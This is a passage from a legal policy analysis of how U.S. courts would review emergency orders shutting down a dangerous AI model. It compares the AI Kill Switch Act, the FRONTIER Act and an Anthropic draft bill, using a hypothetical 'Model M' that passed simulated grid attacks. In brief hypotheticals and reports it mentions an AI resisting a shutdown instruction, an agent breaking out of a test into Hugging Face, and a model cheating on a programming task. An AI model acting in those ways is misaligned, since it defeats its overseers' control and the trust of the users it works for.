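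Expiry can also make the case moot, because federal courts decide only disputes in which a ruling can still make a practical difference to the parties. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to be decided and are reasonably likely to happen again to the same party. The Supreme Court has treated even a two-year order as too short for courts to complete their review, so a 90-day order should easily meet the first condition. The developer would meet the second if the Secretary had renewed the order or threatened to, but not if Model M were obsolete and the Secretary had shown no interest in its successor.

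When officials withdraw an order themselves, the government similarly has to show that it will not do the same thing again, as in the No Fly List case. Lin thought the government had not shown this, because it was still defending its actions and refused to agree to an injunction. By contrast, after OSHA lost in January 2022, it withdrew the vaccine rule and the litigation ended without a final judgment.

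Officials who doubt their legal position have a reason to settle before a judge rules on it. They can use an order to obtain commitments from a developer, lift it within weeks, and rely on the same legal theory again later. The developer could insist on a ruling, but few companies would keep their best product offline to establish a precedent that would also protect their competitors.

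## How Congress could write a reviewable emergency power

Many of the developer's objections to the 90-day order arise because the Secretary has to use a statute that Congress wrote for something else. A statute about dangerous AI models would remove some of those objections. Three proposals for one were circulating in Washington by late 2026, and they differ mainly on whether officials may stop a model before a judge has heard their reasons.

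Two of the three proposals are House bills introduced on July 23, 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. Its main rival, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power and add rules on safety reports and outside audits. The third is a draft that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices and that Politico published in October. It would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model.

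None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, wants it passed before this Congress ends in January, when all unfinished bills expire. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws but has not published new text. Nobody has introduced Anthropic's draft, and the company has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

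| Choice | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What justifies an order | An incident that has already happened | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An imminent risk on the same scale |
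| Who reviews the order | The D.C. Circuit | A federal trial court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit | The judge decides before there is an order |
| Standard of review | Not stated, so probably the APA's | Arbitrary-and-capricious | No deference on any question |

### An incident or a prediction

The Secretary could not issue the 90-day order under the Kill Switch Act, because the bill applies only after a "covered incident" and excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Model M's ten simulated attacks were structured tests. The Secretary could issue the order if, for example, Model M resisted a shutdown instruction in real use, or did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage.

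Even then, the bill might not cover a new model. It applies to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and if the judge counted each model separately, Model M had earned nothing. The Secretary could fix this because the bill requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year. This is the strongest kind of express delegation. The bill does not let the Secretary redefine a covered incident, so a judge would interpret that term independently.

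The testing exception could also cause trouble in practice. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast reported that the breach began inside an internal test of an unreleased model, so a developer could argue that the exception covers a breach like this one. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the test was no longer controlled once the agent got out.

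In another respect, the definition is too broad. A covered incident includes any "loss-of-control scenario," in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that would include a model that cheats on a customer's programming task. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, which would probably rule out a shutdown over something so minor, but with a clearer definition a judge would not have to decide the question.

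A judge can review a past incident more easily than a forecast, but a government that has to wait for an incident cannot prevent the first disaster. The FRONTIER Act allows an order based on a prediction, so it fits Model M better. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. The developer would argue that "imminent" must mean an attack is likely soon. The Secretary would answer that, under this definition, only the risk has to exist now, even if the attack would come much later.

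The Secretary would also have to fit a power-grid attack into one of the FRONTIER Act's categories. One covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which might exclude an attack directed by a hacker. Another covers help with developing or releasing a cyber weapon, but only if that help is not publicly available. The developer could argue that it is, because the best public model succeeded once in ten attempts, and this argument would get stronger as public models caught up. A blackout could cost billions in lost business without destroying $1 billion of property, so the Secretary might have to rely on the threat to people's lives.

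These disputes are real but much narrower than the question of what "dangerous" means. The biggest remaining gap is that the bill requires a "material" risk without specifying how likely the disaster must be. Congress could set a minimum probability, but nobody can yet measure the chance of an attack very well. A threshold based on a model's performance in a standard test would be easier to apply, as long as officials could update the test.

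### Up to 45 days without a judge

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, before ordering a 90-day shutdown. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the provisional order. If the risk was too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing.

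The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to show there that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This is better for the developer than an ordinary APA case, where the challenger has to show what is wrong with the order. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer, and the bill does not define "adequate."

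A provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the shutdown, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew the final order by making a new finding. Model M could therefore be offline for 135 days before the first renewal.

The developer could not challenge the provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one, except by claiming that the statute is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lifted the order on day 44, a court might never decide whether it was lawful. Lutnick's restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, but officials could still use the first as leverage. Congress could fix this by letting courts review provisional orders from the first day, which need not delay the shutdown.

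The Kill Switch Act would let a company reach a court sooner but would offer less protection inside the department. Suppose Model M really did get into a utility's network without anyone asking it to, and the Secretary of Homeland Security shut it down. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The developer could then ask the D.C. Circuit for review within 60 days of the order.

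That bill sets no deadline for the court and no end date for the order. The D.C. Circuit took 206 days to rule on Anthropic's designation, under a statute with the same 60-day filing period. Businesses that rely on a model have reason to worry about an open-ended shutdown, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises concerns about continuity. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider whether its shutdown rules could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether to make companies prepare backups.

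### Persuading a judge first

Under Anthropic's draft, Model M would instead keep running until a court ruled. The department would have to present its own detailed case, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

This design has precedents. The workplace safety statute lets the Labor Secretary ask a trial judge to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can issue an order lasting up to five days without hearing from the employer. Courts can also act quickly at the government's request. In *The Progressive* case, Judge Warren temporarily blocked the hydrogen bomb article within days and granted a preliminary injunction the same month.

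Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill by comparing it with existing powers over workplace and chemical hazards. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used." In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cimino and argues that ordinary workplace dangers are a poor comparison because a mistake with an advanced AI model may be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down immediately, subject to a quick court challenge afterwards.

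Other critics object to the details. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft tells the judge to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. Congress should fix that, though a judge who had just found an imminent risk to more than 50 people would be unlikely to overlook it. Evaluators need no license under Anthropic's draft, so Bullock expects them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. A judge deciding without deference would have good reason to discount such an audit, whether it favored the developer or the department. The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to use licensed auditors, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

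For Model M, the proposals would work out as follows:

| | Kill Switch Act, after a real incident | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M goes offline | Day 0 | Day 0 | When a judge orders it |
| The government answers the developer's objections | By day 7 | By day 40 | In court, normally before any shutdown |
| A court can first step in | Within about a week | Day 45 at the latest, if there is a final order | Day 0 |
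| The order ends unless renewed | No date | Day 135 at the latest | Depends on the judge's order |
| Burden of proof | The developer must show that the Secretary acted unreasonably | The Secretary must show adequate evidence at the hearing, then the developer must show the court that the order is unlawful | The department must prove the danger |

Model M's test results would probably be enough under the FRONTIER Act if the Secretary explained how the simulation relates to a real grid. They might well fall short under Anthropic's draft. If the usual civil standard applied, the department would have to convince the judge that there is, more likely than not, an imminent risk of catastrophe. It would not have to prove that an attack is more likely than not, but ten runs on a simulated network provide little evidence of whether anyone is planning one.

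The cost of waiting for a judge depends on how dangerous the model is. If Model M earns $20 billion a year, each day offline costs its developer about $55 million in sales. If running it for 90 days raises the chance of a $200 billion attack by 1 percentage point, each day online adds about $22 million in expected damage. On those figures, a day of waiting costs less than a day of mistaken shutdown. Waiting costs more if the increase is above roughly 2.5 percentage points, and officials who suspect a danger that large may have no time to prove it. The department would also need to file its request under seal to avoid alerting hackers.

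Congress could combine the two designs. The Secretary could suspend a model immediately in an emergency, but the suspension would end after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it. Judges would have to rule on thin evidence, as they already do when they decide on interim relief.

### Review standards, secrets and other statutes

A statute can let a developer sue and still make judicial review almost meaningless. The FRONTIER Act uses the arbitrary-and-capricious test and lets the judge decide questions of law, but the same provision allows a judge to suspend a final order only after determining that it is unlawful. Normally a challenger can get a suspension by showing that it will probably win. The trial court must set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit and work as fast as possible, but it has no deadline for a decision, so the order could expire before the court rules. A fixed deadline,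 or the ordinary test for suspending an order, would make the right to sue more useful.

Congress could also require more deference than the APA does, as the immigration statute does for findings about persecution, or have courts give no deference, as in Anthropic's draft. As a middle course, it could have judges decide for themselves what the statute's trigger means but defer to the Secretary's technical forecast if the Secretary had disclosed the forecast's uncertainty. The APA already comes close to this, so Congress may not need a special standard.

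Secret evidence is harder to address. At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied," with no exception for classified material. Officials could comply by relying only on evidence they are willing to share, which would work for a finding like the one about Model M. But they would probably resist disclosure if the case depended on intelligence about foreign hackers. In such cases, Congress could require the substitutes that courts have suggested, such as an unclassified summary.

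A careful statute will achieve little if officials can avoid it. The June 2026 order relied on an export law that excludes APA review, and the Kill Switch Act would still let officials use that law. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official restricted a model for that reason in any other way. But an official could give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military, or give no reason, as Lutnick did in his letter. The developer would then have to prove the real reason.

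Anthropic's draft also bars other agencies and officials from suspending a model, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, but Cimino wrote that the draft would not replace export controls. Both statements can be true if requiring an export license does not count as suspending a model, but in June a license requirement took two models offline for everyone. If Congress wants courts to review such requirements, it should say expressly whether the new procedure applies to them.

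### A lawsuit with no government finding

In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five companies to freeze the development of frontier AI, the most advanced models, according to Just Security's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies*. They want a court to act without any agency, so there is no danger finding for a judge to review, and the deference that courts give to official predictions would not help either side.

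The nonprofits would ordinarily have to prove their case with their own experts, whom the companies could cross-examine. They might also obtain the companies' internal test results, and a judge could learn more from those than from ten government test runs. But a freeze on development concerns models that nobody has built, and their danger is harder to prove than Model M's.

The nonprofits must also show that they have a right to sue, which is a serious obstacle in federal court, and that the companies are breaking some law. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away people who feared government surveillance because the harm they predicted was not "certainly impending." The nonprofits could argue that a substantial risk is enough, which the Court has sometimes accepted, but they would still have to connect that risk to themselves and to these five companies.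 A judge might also doubt that freezing five companies would prevent the harm if their rivals could carry on.

A federal agency with a statute like Anthropic's draft would avoid most of these problems, because Congress would have given it the right to sue and told the judge what the agency must prove. The draft would also make private lawsuits harder. Hashim reports that it would stop state legislatures or courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity rule is aimed at federal officials, and a judge would probably not read it as limiting courts.

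### What clear wording cannot remove

If a statute named AI models and described the risk, the developer could no longer argue that Congress never gave the Secretary this power. The major questions objection would largely disappear too, and the government would no longer need to find a foreign interest in Model M or prove an emergency under a law about something else. The developer could still argue that the test does not support the forecast or that officials ignored a milder measure. Congress could bar those arguments, as it did for export controls, but that would leave courts little to review.

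Constitutional objections would remain, although good drafting can weaken some of them. The demand for a fair hearing is the easiest to meet. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would usually hear the developer before a shutdown. The two House bills are more open to challenge on this point. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer might wait 40 days for an answer, compared with five days for the mine owner in the 1981 case. The Kill Switch Act is faster, but it does not guarantee the developer a hearing on the shutdown or access to the evidence.

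The free-speech claim would also survive. If Congress held hearings and made its own findings about AI and cyberattacks, a court might give them some of the weight Congress received in the TikTok case, but the government would still have to show that each order did not burden far more speech than necessary. The Kill Switch Act's requirement of a proportionate response would help the government show this, because it points officials toward measures such as suspending particular accounts. The FRONTIER Act raises a further problem because an order could stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, and a ban on publication is closer to the encryption cases than a ban on running a service is.

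Retaliation is the hardest objection to address through drafting, because an official can use even a clearly defined power to punish a critic. The FRONTIER Act preserves immediate review of claims that the statute or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A claim that a particular order punished the developer's speech does not obviously fall within that exception, so it might have to wait for a final order. A judge would have good reason to read the exception broadly, especially if the final order might never come. Congress could settle the question with a few words extending the exception to constitutional challenges to individual orders.
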